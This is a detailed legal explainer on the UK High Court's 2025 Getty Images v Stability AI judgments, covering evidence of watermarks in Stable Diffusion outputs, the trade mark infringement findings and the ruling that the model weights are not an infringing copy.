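The experts thought Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were, because the models had trained on pictures with the same captions. They thought Stability's DiffusionDB prompts probably understated it, because that collection leaned towards artists. Brox called Getty's tests an "adversarial attack", meaning a legitimate way to show that a model can do something, but not how often it does so. The judge could not determine the probability of a watermark appearing from any of the experiments.

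### Pictures made by outside users

Getty also collected 26 pictures that other people had made. It knew the full prompt for only eight of them and the model version for only six. Five of the six came from v2.1, though Getty conceded that the watermark on one was too blurred to count.

The remaining v2.1 pictures were strong evidence because the known prompts were ordinary. One user had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging". Another had asked for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom, and complained in December 2022 that half of the results bore something like Getty's grey watermark. Brox accepted that these prompts had none of the features he thought made a watermark more likely.

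The judge had to infer from dates that v1.x had generated two sets of images with iStock watermarks among them. On 27 August 2022, days after the public release, a Reddit user posted four pictures of a factory made with a "vector art" prompt, and at least one had a clear iStock watermark. On 1 October, an American user told Getty about a prompt that produced an iStock watermark in "well over 50%" of the images. The evidence suggested that v1.5 came out after both dates.

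The only SD XL example was an image of a steampunk musician, dated 4 March 2023, more than a month before the model's first public release. The image had appeared in an internal Stability chat, and the judge attributed it to a development version.

Getty could not show that anyone had made any of these pictures in the UK. The judge still accepted them as evidence about British users, because nothing suggested that the model worked differently in different countries.

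### Were Getty's prompts contrived?

Stability said that Getty's experiments proved nothing about normal use because the prompts were contrived. Varty's evidence supported this objection. She was interested only in getting watermarks, and would have kept using a prompt that gave ugly or absurd pictures as long as the pictures had watermarks. The experiments could still help Getty if real users wrote similar prompts for their own reasons, so the judge considered each kind of prompt in turn.

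Getty suggested that people might paste in its captions as prompts to get similar pictures without paying for a licence. It had analysed 470,000 prompts from users of its own image generator and found 690 in which five or more words matched a Getty caption, or about 15 in every 10,000. Stability compared this with 10,000 prompts that people had sent to SD XL and v1.6 on three days in March and April 2025. One matched, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. Andrea Gagliano, who leads Getty's work on AI, accepted in cross-examination that the point she had meant to prove was "demonstrably wrong".

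The comparison is less informative about people who used v1.x and v2.x in 2022, because the sample contained none of their prompts. Stability also claimed that its 1,000 DiffusionDB prompts, which did come from v1.x users, included no Getty captions. The judge did not accept this because Stability had not explained how it knew. But the burden of proof was on Getty, which could not produce anyone who had pasted a caption into Stable Diffusion and received a watermark.

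She therefore disregarded the exact captions and the reworded ones, which took the user even more effort. She also rejected prompts modelled loosely on Getty's captions. One of these described an imaginary footballer, "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur", celebrating a victory over Arsenal. It followed the sentence structure of Getty's news captions, and there was no evidence that ordinary users wrote in that style.

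The judge accepted the two short phrases, "vector art" and "news photo". The Reddit post showed that real users typed "vector art". Getty's example for "news photo" was a picture of Donald Trump behind bars generated by v1.5, which was no longer part of the case. Stability added that, according to its documentation, realistic pictures of people and events were outside the model's intended scope. The judge saw no reason why this would stop people from "playing around". She inferred that people in Britain had used "news photo" with the versions in dispute, and that at least one of them had probably received a Getty watermark from each of v1.2, v1.3, v1.4 and v2.1. One picture from another version is weak evidence for this inference, but the low threshold and the enormous number of images make it reasonable.

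### The findings for each version

On all the evidence, the judge reached these conclusions about real users in the UK:

| Version | Means of access considered | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 to v1.4 | Programming interface; DreamStudio for v1.4 only | Proved | Proved |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | Downloads and hosted services | Proved | Not proved |
| SD XL | Downloads and hosted services | Not proved | Not proved |
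| v1.6 | Hosted services | Not proved | Not proved |

The judge could not say how many watermarks had appeared. A finding that one had appeared did not by itself establish infringement, which also depended on how closely the watermark resembled the registered trade mark.

Stability's concessions helped Getty on the early versions. Besides the "non-trivial" incidence of watermarks in v1.x, Stability accepted in its opening submissions that v2.1 could generate them "without contrivance". It called the number insignificant, but this did not matter because a single watermark was enough.

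Getty asked the judge to infer that SD XL and v1.6 generated watermarks as earlier versions had. She refused, because Stability had worked to remove watermarked pictures from the training data and nobody had found a watermark from ordinary use of either model after its release. The four pictures from Getty's output tests did not change her mind, since they came from the kinds of prompt she had already rejected. Those pictures do show that the later models could still generate a Getty watermark. Her finding therefore concerns what Getty had proved about actual use and does not mean that the filters removed every trace of the watermark.

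Getty argued that the lack of examples was unsurprising because people discard spoilt pictures. The judge agreed that they usually would, but Reddit users had posted watermarks from the earlier versions and apparently none from the later ones. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter, and the company was in contact with customers worldwide.

Much better evidence was available from DreamStudio, whose users had generated more than 243 million images that Stability still held. Stability's lawyers told Getty this in June 2024, but said that transferring the images would take 472 hours and that storing them would be "incredibly expensive". Getty did not pursue it. The judge held that Getty could have analysed or sampled the images and, having chosen not to, could not complain about the result. A random sample would have avoided the argument over contrived prompts and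 might have shown how often watermarks appeared.

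## The trade mark ruling of November 2025

For its trade mark claim, Getty had to prove that watermarks had appeared in Britain. Under the Trade Marks Act 1994, it also had to show that Stability itself had used the sign in the course of trade and in relation to goods or services. The claim had to meet at least one of the Act's three tests: an identical sign for identical goods or services (section 10(1)), a similar sign likely to confuse the public (section 10(2)), or harm to a mark's reputation or free-riding on it, even without confusion (section 10(3)).

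The High Court upheld the claim under section 10(1) for iStock watermarks generated by v1.x. It upheld the claim under section 10(2) for those watermarks and for Getty Images watermarks generated by v2.x. The claim under section 10(3) failed on every ground. The v1.x findings cover only images made through Stability's own services, because the judge held that Stability did not publish the downloadable files.

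### The average consumer

Courts decide many trade mark questions from the viewpoint of the "average consumer", a legal construct rather than a statistical average. This person is reasonably well informed and careful, but rarely sees the mark and the sign side by side and has to rely on an imperfect memory. A court can find infringement even if many consumers would not be confused, provided a significant proportion would be.

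By the end of the trial, both sides accepted that there were at least three kinds of average consumer, one for each way of using the model. People who downloaded the weights were technically skilled, those who connected to Stability's programming interface had a good level of technical knowledge, and DreamStudio users needed no technical knowledge. The judge found that a significant proportion of the first two groups would understand how engineers had trained the model and why it produced watermarks, but that a significant proportion of DreamStudio users would not.

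Getty argued that ordinary members of the public would pay little attention to the pictures, while Stability said that every user would pay "the highest degree of attention". The judge thought anyone who writes a prompt will look at the result with at least moderate care, and that some people making pictures for work will look very closely.

Getty also proposed a fourth group, people with little technical knowledge who see a generated picture that a friend or colleague shows them. This would have helped its case, since such people might not know where the picture came from. But Getty had not pleaded the point, and the judge found the scenario unrealistic. Users wanted pictures that looked good, and the only people known to have shared watermarked ones did so on internet forums to point out the watermarks.

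The parties also disagreed about how much context counted. Getty wanted to confine it to what was on the screen when the watermark appeared. Stability wanted to add everything a user would have seen earlier, including its legal terms. DreamStudio's terms made users "solely responsible" for the content they generated, and the licence for v2.x made them "accountable" for it. The judge followed the Court of Appeal's decision in *Specsavers v Asda*, under which the context includes all the circumstances likely to operate in the consumer's mind. The judge therefore had to work out what users would have read and remembered.

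The judge found that people who downloaded the model would read the model card, a short document describing its uses and limits. They would probably not read the licence, which was dense, was behind a link and did not have to be accepted. Stability said a careful consumer would read it anyway, citing a case about a chicken shop in which the Court of Appeal had refused to count drunk customers as average consumers. She did not think skipping a licence was comparable. DreamStudio users had to accept the terms, so she assumed they would at least skim them, but not that they would recall the details when a picture appeared.

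### Who uses the watermark

Stability's main defence was that the user makes the image, not Stability. Several rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which English courts still apply in this field, gave this argument some support. In *Google France*, advertisers paid for their advertisements to appear when people searched for a trade mark. The court held that the advertisers were using the mark, while Google had only created "the technical conditions" for that use. It also held that eBay does not use the marks that appear in its customers' offers, and that Amazon did not use a perfume brand by storing bottles for an independent seller. Use requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act.

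Stability's barrister, Hugo Cuddigan, argued in closing that the user was completely in control of the model. When the judge questioned this, he accepted that it was an overstatement and that control was a "nuanced" issue. She preferred the account of Getty's expert, Professor Farid. He said that someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel, whereas a user of Stable Diffusion writes a prompt, pushes a button and loses control over what comes out. A detailed prompt gives the user more influence, but a model never trained on pictures of dogs will not draw a dog, whatever the prompt.

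One of Stability's witnesses said that the company scanned prompts on its hosted services for the names of celebrities, changed them where necessary, and checked finished pictures for harmful content before returning them.

The judge concluded that Stability had done much more than create the technical conditions for somebody else's use. From v2.0 onwards it had chosen the training data and filters, and it was responsible for the resulting weights. The watermarks appeared because of that data. Both sides agreed that no user wanted them, which made it hard to argue that users controlled when they appeared. On this point the judge accepted Getty's submission that only Stability had any meaningful control.

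This reasoning fits v2.x better than v1.x, which CompVis had trained. For v1.x, the judge held that Stability took responsibility for the model, including its training data, by offering it through its own services. So a company that hosts a model trained by others may also be responsible for the marks that model generates. For v2.x, the ruling also covers downloaded copies, which generate pictures on the user's own computer without any involvement by Stability at that moment.

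The requirement that the use be "in the course of trade" was easier to meet. Stability ran a business, and customers paid for DreamStudio and the programming interface. In a footnote to its closing submissions, Stability suggested that the only use was private use by the consumer. The suggestion failed because it assumed that the consumer had total control.

### Whether the watermark conveys a message about origin

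A sign is used "in relation to" goods or services only if consumers are liable to take it as indicating where those goods or services come from. Stability relied on an older case about collectable cards with photographs of England footballers, whose shirts carried the three lions badge. The court in that case held that the publisher had not used the badge as a sign for its cards. Stability argued that a generated watermark likewise did not indicate origin, because users would recognise it as a by-product of the model's training.

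The judge agreed that technically informed users would not think Getty had supplied the picture, but they might still think Getty had licensed its photographs for training. Less experienced users of DreamStudio might believe either. Stability's name on the DreamStudio page did not rule out a commercial arrangement with Getty. People's familiarity with watermarks made the problem worse, because they knew a watermark usually means somebody expects a licence fee.

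Stability also pointed to the photographer's name, which is always legible beneath a genuine Getty watermark but was garbled in the generated ones. The judge doubted that consumers would remember this detail or think it important. David Stanley, a witness for Getty, said its customers were busy and failed to notice many things.

There was little evidence of actual confusion. The best example was an American who wrote to Getty in October 2022 about a prompt that kept producing iStock watermarks. He asked whether he could legally use the pictures and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When Getty replied that there was no affiliation, he wrote, "I kind of assumed as much". Stability took this to mean he had never been misled, but the judge thought he had been confused enough to ask.

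A single ambiguous exchange is weak evidence, but courts do not require proof of actual confusion, and users who discard a spoilt picture have no reason to contact Getty. The finding about technically informed users is more debatable. Taylor Wessing (2025) found it surprising, and suspected that the judge did not want developers to escape liability merely because consumers know that most training data is unlicensed. Some users in the Reddit posts in evidence seemed to know that Getty had not consented, while others gave no sign of knowing, so the posts supported both sides.

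Stability's last objection was that users saw the watermark only after they had chosen the product, whereas a brand normally influences the choice. The judge rejected this in light of *Iconix v Dream Pairs*, where the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that confusion after a sale can count.

### The four images

No two generated watermarks are exactly alike, so the court could not compare one standard sign with the registered marks. Under an order of 22 May 2025, the parties argued the comparison on four images:

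| Image | Version | Origin | Difference from the mark | Identical? | Likely to confuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | v2.1 | Getty's experiments, exact caption | Added apostrophe, missing space | Disregarded | Disregarded |
| First Japanese Temple Garden | v2.1 | Outside user | Extra letter: "imaiges" | No | Yes |
| Spaceships | v1.2 | Getty's experiments, "vector art" prompt | None that mattered | Yes | Yes |
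| Dreaming | Unknown | Outside user, "vector art" prompt | None that mattered | Yes | Yes |

A sign counts as identical if it reproduces the whole mark, or if the differences are so small that the average consumer may not notice them. In an earlier case, a judge treated "Web-Sphere" as identical to WEBSPHERE. Four of Getty's five registrations are for words alone and cover them in any typeface, so the style of the model's lettering did not matter.

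**The Spaceships Image** has the iStock name repeated across the background, and the spaceships partly hide some of the repetitions. Stability argued that this made the name an integral part of the picture. The judge thought consumers would still see the same word. Getty's solicitor had generated the image for the lawsuit, but the judge accepted it as representative because of its "vector art" prompt.

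The Dreaming Image came from a real user and also showed the iStock name clearly, but nobody knew which version of Stable Diffusion had produced it. For that reason, the judgment's main discussion bases the section 10(1) finding on the Spaceships Image alone, although the summary at the end names both images. This difference doesn't affect the result, because the Spaceships Image is known to come from v1.2.

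**The Obama Image** had the clearest Getty Images watermark. The watermark differed from the registered words only by an apostrophe after the final "s" and a missing space, and the judge said she would have found it identical. But she disregarded the image because its prompt was an exact Getty caption, a kind of prompt she had already rejected.

**The First Japanese Temple Garden Image** came from a real user with an ordinary prompt, but the word "images" in its watermark seemed to contain a second "i". Getty said this was a barely visible shadow that might belong to the scene behind. The judge found it no fainter than the other letters and thought it changed how the word looked and sounded. She also examined six other Getty Images watermarks from real users and found none identical to Getty's trade marks.

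Getty may have had better examples, because its experiments had also produced watermarks with "news photo", the other phrase the judge had accepted. But it made no specific submissions about those pictures at the trial. After reading the draft judgment, Getty asked the judge to consider 17 more images from its experiments. She refused, saying that a trial "is not a dress rehearsal". Getty therefore won nothing for the Getty Images watermarks from v1.x, although the judge had found that users in Britain had probably received some. Taylor Wessing advised other brand owners not to tie their claims too closely to a few examples.

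### Identical goods or services

Section 10(1) also requires that the defendant's goods or services match those listed in the registration. Getty registered its marks between 2001 and 2012, long before the release of Stable Diffusion. Stability argued that reading those lists to include AI-generated pictures would rely on hindsight. The judge agreed that the words must keep the meaning they had at the date of registration, but held that they can cover a new variant of something already on the list.

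For the iStock marks, the judge found a match in "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics" and, for the hosted services, in "digital imaging services". The second phrase was vague, but its core included the use of online software to create digital images. She rejected Getty's argument that the outputs were "photographs", because Stable Diffusion does not take photographs, even if some people call its pictures photos. She compared this to an earlier ruling that jam is not a dessert sauce, although people sometimes put it on desserts.

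The law presumes that confusion is likely when a sign is identical to a trade mark and is used for identical goods or services. Stability did not plead a case to rebut that presumption, so Getty won under section 10(1) for the iStock watermarks.

### Likelihood of confusion

Section 10(2) suited Getty's evidence better because the sign need only be similar to the mark. Stability conceded that the signs were similar, and that the goods and services on which Getty chiefly relied were too. The remaining question was whether a significant proportion of the public was likely to be confused.

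The extra "i" in the temple garden picture mattered much less here. The judge considered the watermark highly similar to Getty's mark, especially for someone relying on memory. It lay across the picture as watermarks usually do, and the picture looked like one Getty might offer. Many of the pictures from Getty's experiments did not, because they showed distorted faces or people with too many limbs.

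Getty's marks were also highly distinctive, which makes confusion more likely. The judge thought DreamStudio users would not expect a major company to let others use its pictures and name without permission. They would either think the picture came from Getty itself or assume a licence or some other economic link. For the other two groups, she relied on her finding that many would assume a licence for the training.

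Getty therefore succeeded for iStock watermarks from v1.x and for Getty Images watermarks from v2.x. The second finding rests only on the temple garden picture, which v2.1 generated, so the detailed conclusion names v2.1, while the summary at the end refers to v2.x in general. The judge did not examine any individual watermark from v2.0 for confusion.

She also warned that other watermarks from the same versions would not automatically infringe. The more distorted the watermark or the picture, the more likely a consumer is to realise that Getty has nothing to do with it, so a grey smudge would probably not infringe.

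### Harm to the marks' reputation

Stability accepted that Getty's marks had a reputation and that consumers would link the watermarks to them. Under section 10(3), Getty still had to prove one of three kinds of injury: dilution, which weakens a mark's ability to identify its owner's goods; tarnishment, which makes the mark less attractive; or unfair advantage, which is free-riding on the mark's reputation. Getty also had to show that consumers had changed their economic behaviour or were seriously likely to do so. A court can deduce this from the circumstances but cannot merely assume it.

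Getty argued in its written case on dilution that people would use Stable Diffusion to get similar pictures without paying for a licence. The judge found this illogical as a trade mark complaint because the claim could concern only watermarked pictures. The "crafty consumer" who wanted to avoid a watermark and a fee would end up with another watermark. At trial Getty argued instead that a "proliferation" of watermarked pictures would weaken its marks. But it had not estimated how many there were, and the later models were no longer part of the claim.

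The tarnishment claim relied mainly on pornography. In Getty's experiments, v1.2, v1.4 and v2.1 had produced 19 watermarked pictures of a famous singer partly undressed, in response to prompts that did not ask for nudity. The judge accepted that this could have happened to a real user, but there was no evidence that it had. She thought that people who came across such a picture by accident would probably have complained, and that those who wanted pornography would not take a watermark on it as a message from Stability or Getty. In an earlier dispute about the evidence, Getty's barrister had told the Court of Appeal that users rather than Stability choose the prompts for such pictures.

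Getty also complained about fake news photographs and poor quality. There was no evidence that anyone had used the models to make deepfakes that spread misinformation. On quality, the judge accepted that a distorted picture might still look real enough for people to blame Getty for it, and that there "might have been scope" for a claim if this had happened to real users. But she could not tell whether, or how often, it had. Getty had again made no timely submissions about the "news photo" pictures.

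The claim of unfair advantage was the weakest. It was hard to see what Stability gained from watermarks, since they made pictures unusable for most purposes. The company had also tried to filter watermarked pictures out of its training data.

Much of this failure came from a lack of evidence about how many people had seen the watermarks. Getty needed only one suitable watermark for its claims under sections 10(1) and 10(2), but it could hardly show that its reputation had suffered without that evidence.

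### Why the judge left passing off undecided

The judge was not sure that Getty was right to say its passing off claim would succeed or fail with its trade mark claim. Passing off arguably does not cover confusion that arises only after customers have chosen the product. Users of Stable Diffusion saw a watermark only once they had downloaded the model or signed up for a service.

Getty had not addressed this difficulty. The judge offered both sides a chance to make further submissions after they had read the draft, and neither took it. She left the question open because she did not think passing off would add anything to Getty's success on trade marks.

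### A narrow win or a wider precedent

Mrs Justice Smith described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope", which is accurate about Getty's practical success. She found infringement by reference to three images, could not say how many similar ones existed, and dismissed the claim over SD XL and v1.6. In December 2025, she noted that Stability had given a voluntary undertaking and had retired all the relevant versions.

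Getty instead emphasised the principle, saying in a statement reproduced in SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* that the court had "rejected Stability AI's attempt to hold the user responsible". The law firm Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) predicted that the division of responsibility between platforms and users would affect how companies design AI services. The firm's *Trade mark liability in the age of generative AI* (2026) called marks in AI outputs an "underappreciated risk" for platforms, which had often avoided liability in the past, as Google did.

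The judgment supports this wider reading where a mark appears without the user asking for it. The judge reasoned that the developer chooses the training data and that the data causes the mark to appear, and this reasoning could apply to many other models. Taylor Wessing observed that developers are keen to remove watermarks but have less reason to filter out other brands, so later claimants may find it easier to show that a current model infringes.

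The law is much less clear when a user asks for a brand by name. The judge said that consumers' sense of responsibility for a picture may depend on whether they deliberately tried to generate it, and her finding on control relied heavily on the fact that nobody wanted the watermarks. A developer could therefore argue that a user who requests a handbag with a famous logo is the one using the mark. But Taylor Wessing pointed out that such a user is more likely to show the picture to other people, which could help the brand owner prove confusion.

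Applying the ruling to text would be a further step. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, suggested that the ruling might give hope to publishers whose names appear in the output of language models, if copyright does not protect their content. A publisher would still have to show that readers take its name as a sign of commercial origin. Getty could rely on a watermark that closely resembled its own in appearance and placement, whereas a chatbot may mention a newspaper simply to identify the source of a fact.

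## The copyright ruling of November 2025: whether the model is an infringing copy

Far more was at stake in Getty's copyright claim, which targeted the model itself, than in its trade mark success, which concerned a few watermarked pictures. CMS thought a copyright win for Getty might have led to injunctions against the UK distribution of any AI tool trained on a claimant's works, even one trained overseas.

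Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided two questions that she described as novel in ruling on Getty's claim that the model was an infringing copy. She agreed with Getty that an "article" under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 can be intangible. But the claim failed because she also held that an "infringing copy" must have been or contained a copy at some point, and Getty accepted that the model's weights contained no copy of its pictures.

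### The four sections of the Act

| Section of the CDPA | Rule |
|---|---|
| 17 | Copying a picture means reproducing it "in any material form", which includes storing it "in any medium by electronic means". Transient copies count. |
| 22 | A person infringes by importing an article that is an infringing copy, unless it is for private and domestic use. The person must know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. |
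| 23 | The same applies to possessing such an article in the course of a business, selling it, hiring it out or distributing it. |
| 27 | An article is an infringing copy if its making infringed copyright (subsection 2). It is also one if somebody has imported it, or proposes to, and its making in the UK would have infringed (subsection 3). |

Section 27(3) requires a court to consider whether making an imported article would have infringed copyright if it had been made in the UK. For example, a factory abroad that presses pirate DVDs of a film doesn't infringe UK copyright, but it would have if it had pressed them in Birmingham. The discs are therefore infringing copies when they arrive in the UK, and an importer who has reason to believe so is liable. The subsection prevents people from infringing abroad and then bringing the results into the country. The intellectual property firm Carpmaels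 & Ransford (2026) also uses counterfeit DVDs to explain it in *Getty v Stability AI*.

With a DVD, it makes no difference whether section 27(3) concerns the manufacturing process or the finished product, because the factory copies the film and the disc contains it. The distinction can matter for an AI model, because engineers copy millions of photographs onto servers to train it, but the resulting file of numbers may not contain any of them.

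### Getty's argument

Getty no longer claimed that any training took place in the UK, so it could rely only on section 27(3). Its argument had six steps:

1. The article is the set of model weights.
2. An article does not have to be a physical object.
3. People in the UK downloaded the weights, which amounts to importing them.
4. Making the weights means training them, and training works by exposing them repeatedly to pictures, which "fundamentally alters" them.
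5. The training involved storing copies of Getty's pictures, and storing a picture without permission is copying under section 17.
6. Making the weights in the UK would therefore have infringed Getty's copyright, so they are an infringing copy.

Stability accepted the technical facts in the fourth and fifth steps. It argued that an article must be tangible and that an infringing copy must be a copy. It called Getty's interpretation "exorbitant". According to CMS, Stability also told the court that the concept of copying runs through the Act "like a stick of rock".

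Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures, because this was irrelevant on its reading of section 27(3). If the court had accepted that reading, Getty would not have needed to show that the model had memorised any photographs. But this meant the claim depended entirely on the meaning of "its making" in that section.

### What the weights contain

The judge thought she could not decide whether Stable Diffusion could be an infringing copy without understanding what it was. She accepted the evidence of Stability's expert, Professor Brox, which Getty did not challenge. He said that a diffusion model learns the statistics of patterns associated with concepts in the captions and uses them to produce new pictures, and that it does not store its training pictures.

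The technical primer that both sides agreed on explains how training can go wrong. A network trained for too long on the same pictures, or on pictures that are too similar, may use some of its weights to memorise individual examples, even while most of its weights still represent general patterns. The main risk comes from duplicated pictures, especially unusual ones that fit no wider pattern. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-copies of training pictures, as well as pictures derived wholly or partly from one.

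The judge found no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works, or that it had produced a picture derived from one. Getty did not suggest that training had given special emphasis to any particular work. Getty photographs had contributed to the generated picture of Klopp, but that is weak evidence that the model's weights contain any one of them.

Brox supported his account by pointing out that the weights of v1.x take up 3.44 gigabytes, while the pictures listed in LAION-5B take up about 220 terabytes. The weights amount to about 0.6 bytes per entry in the dataset, less than a computer normally uses for one letter of text.

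The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because CompVis did not train v1.x on all of LAION-5B. The first stage of training processed about 485 million pictures, which would leave about seven bytes for each. That is still far too little to store a picture, which consists of 16,384 numbers even after the autoencoder has compressed it.

The calculation therefore proves that the model cannot contain all of its training pictures, or even a large share of them. It proves much less about any one picture, because a model need not divide its capacity equally among them. An average picture in the dataset takes up about 38 kilobytes, so the 12 million Getty pictures listed in one large subset would need about 450 gigabytes, 130 times the size of the weights. The seventeen works that Getty chose to illustrate infringement would need only about 640 kilobytes, roughly one five-thousandth of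 the size of the weights. So the size comparison could not show whether the model had memorised any of these works, and on that point the judge relied on the lack of evidence and on Getty's own position.

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama (2025), defends this part of the ruling against critics who point to well-known examples of memorisation. It argues, fairly, that a model that can draw Iron Man has not necessarily memorised every other picture in its training data, so claimants have to show that it memorised their own works. The post also considers memorisation mostly irrelevant unless it could lead to infringing outputs. That is harder to reconcile with section 17, because storing a file that contains a copy of a picture is copying, even if nobody ever prompts the model to show the picture.

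Getty could have argued that the weights store its pictures in some indirect form. Taylor Wessing (2025) suggested several versions of this argument, such as that the weights contain a residue of each work, or instructions for drawing it. A court might then treat the weights as a kind of compressed file. The firm thought such an argument might have some chance of success if the works were unusually original, there was evidence of overfitting, and the outputs closely resembled the originals.

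If the weights contained a copy, the consequences would go beyond the claim Getty brought, because everyone who downloaded them in the UK would make another copy there. That would be primary infringement, for which even an innocent user is liable. Adde (2026), a barrister at Hogarth Chambers who covered the case, concluded that rights holders need to understand precisely how a model uses their works.

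### The first holding: an article can be intangible

The CDPA has no definition of "article" that applies here. Getty pointed out that people speak of news articles and articles of a constitution. Stability relied on a legal dictionary that lists how statutes and courts have used the word, and said none of the examples covered anything intangible. The judge thought the word had no clear meaning outside its context. Sections 22 and 23 refer to an article which is an infringing copy, so she first asked whether an infringing copy could be intangible.

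She found the answer in section 17. It covers storage "in any medium", a phrase that in her view "could hardly be more broad or generic". When Parliament passed the Act in 1988, the available media were physical ones such as floppy disks and magnetic tape. But courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", so they apply it to later technology even if nobody foresaw it. The new situation must still be of the same kind as those the Act was meant to cover, or fall within its clear purpose, and judges cannot fill gaps by guessing what Parliament would have done.

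The judge held that cloud storage was close enough to the older methods, and that including it served the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners. She noted that the Court of Justice of the European Union had also treated saving a work in the cloud as reproducing it. An electronic copy stored in the cloud could therefore be an infringing copy, and so an article.

The judge's description of the cloud is the weakest part of this reasoning. She called it intangible, with "no physical instantiation", but files in the cloud are stored on drives in data centres. Stability's defence to the training claim had depended on where those machines were. The real change since 1988 is in how people deliver software, because a British user can now receive a file without any disc crossing the border.

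Her argument from purpose accounts for this change better. She said that if only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection when a copy is electronic and people deal with it electronically. CMS agreed, calling the alternative "bizarre" because the Act would cover a model that arrived on a USB stick but not the same model downloaded from the internet.

Stability also argued that people can import or possess only physical things. It cited a case about shoes, which were imported when they physically arrived, and others in which courts had held that nobody can possess information. The judge replied that none of those courts was interpreting sections 22 and 23.

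Stability also relied on section 56, which deals with the resale of electronic copies. If a buyer was allowed to make a backup and later passes on the original, any backup the buyer keeps becomes an infringing copy. Stability argued that Parliament needed this rule because electronic copies would not otherwise count as infringing copies. The judge thought the rule was needed instead because the buyer originally had permission to make the backup. She also declined to consult the parliamentary debates of the time, because she did not find the Act ambiguous and the passages Stability cited seemed to be mainly about broadcasts and cable programmes.

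Taylor Wessing thought the ruling in effect allowed a claim over an infringing copy without any need for an article, contrary to the wording and structure of the Act. It also doubted that authors would otherwise be unprotected, since the rules on primary infringement could apply. The second point is strong for ordinary pirated files, because anyone who downloads one in the UK makes a new copy there. Whoever puts the file online may also be communicating the work to the public, which the Act reserves to the copyright owner.

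Australian law avoids the difficulty because its statutory section on selling and other dealings expressly provides that "article" includes an electronic copy, as JWS's *Australia's AI copyright questions still unanswered after Getty v Stability AI* explains.

The holding matters well beyond AI. In *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, Ives, Houston and Barker expected copyright owners to welcome both the holding and the judge's view that a download can count as importation. Getty's claim still failed, because it also depended on the meaning of "infringing copy".

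### A copy that lasts a fraction of a second

Both sides relied on an earlier High Court decision about the PlayStation 2. In *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors* (2004), Mr Justice Laddie considered the Messiah 2 chip, which Gaynor Ball sold in the UK. Once fitted, it let the console play unauthorised copies of games and games from other regions. Under the law that applied until October 2003, Ball was liable only if he knew, or had reason to believe, that people would use the chip to make "infringing copies".

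When somebody starts a game, the console copies data from the disc into its working memory, where each piece remains for a fraction of a second. Ball's barrister said this was too brief to turn the memory into an infringing article. He accepted that a different kind of chip, which keeps data until told to delete it, would be an infringing article even if the user erased the copy within a second or two. But he could not say how long a copy had to last.

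Laddie rejected the argument. He wrote that the memory chip is always an article, but "only an infringing article for a short time". He also said that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". The Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal later likewise held that copying a work into a console's memory is an act reserved to the copyright owner.

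Getty argued that Laddie's remarks about manner and retention showed that the process of making an article decides whether it infringes, and that the article need not keep a copy. It said its case was stronger than Sony's because the memory chip had existed before anyone copied a game into it, whereas Getty's pictures were copied while the model was being made. Getty therefore argued that the model was an infringing copy "as soon as it is made". Stability relied on the words "for a short time", which implied that the chip infringed only while it contained the game.

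CMS thought the two passages seemed to conflict. They are consistent if Laddie was discussing only how long a copy has to last, which was what Ball's barrister had asked him to decide. On that reading, he held that a very brief copy is enough, and did not consider an article that had never contained one. In Getty's case, the closest equivalent to the console's memory is the memory of the graphics processors in the American data centres, which briefly held the photographs, but nobody imported those processors into the UK.

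### The second holding: an infringing copy must be a copy

The judge began with the phrase "infringing copy". Getty argued that section 27 defines the whole phrase, leaving little room for arguments about its context. She disagreed, relying on a case about the term "pensionable service" in the Pensions Act 1995. The judge in that case had held that a defined expression is seldom an arbitrary label, so its ordinary meaning can help a court interpret the definition. She also thought that the meaning of "copy" under section 17 had to inform the meaning of "infringing copy".

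She found support for this in *Sony v Ball*, where a console's memory became an infringing copy when the game data entered it and ceased to be one when the data disappeared. An article that has never contained a copy therefore cannot become an infringing copy. Getty had accused Stability of arguing that the copy must remain in the article, but the judge noted that Stability argued only that the article must have contained a copy at some point.

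Stable Diffusion's weights did not meet that requirement. Training on Getty's pictures had changed them, but the judge described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived" and considered the copying during development "of no relevance".

She also rejected Getty's argument that the weights, as an intangible article, were made through training. She distinguished between creating the information and producing a record of it, and held that only producing the record can count as making. The record is what enters the UK. On this view, the relevant act is writing the final numbers to a file, which would not copy any photograph even if it happened in the UK.

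If this distinction is right, it defeats Getty's argument even on a literal reading of section 27(3). But the judge explained it only briefly, and it is hard to apply to training. The program changes the weights in the computer's memory at every step, so it creates the information and records it at the same time. Engineers also save the weights during training to files called checkpoints, and v1.1 to v1.4 were such checkpoints. It is not obvious why saving the file should count as making the weights when the months of computation before it do not.

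### Must the making produce a copy?

The most detailed criticism came from Carpmaels & Ransford, which thought the judge had probably misinterpreted section 27(3). The subsection does not expressly require the finished article to contain anything. It begins "An article is also an infringing copy if", and the firm argued that "also" introduces a separate and equal definition, under which the making matters as much as the importation. The firm argued that making the weights includes the copying on which their training relied, just as making a cake includes choosing, buying and mixing the ingredients, even though nobody can recover them from the finished sponge.

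The point about "also" is weak. The word separates section 27(3), on articles made abroad, from section 27(2), on articles whose making infringed UK copyright. Both sections use "its making", which presumably means the same in each. The cake comparison is more persuasive, because few people would say that making a model consists only of saving a file.

Even so, the Act requires that the making "constituted" an infringement, not merely that it included one. Pressing a pirate DVD is itself an infringement. Training a model involves copying photographs, but also a great deal of computation that copies nothing. The judge relied on a similar distinction when she said that section 27 is not concerned with a process that may involve infringement but produces something that is not a copy.

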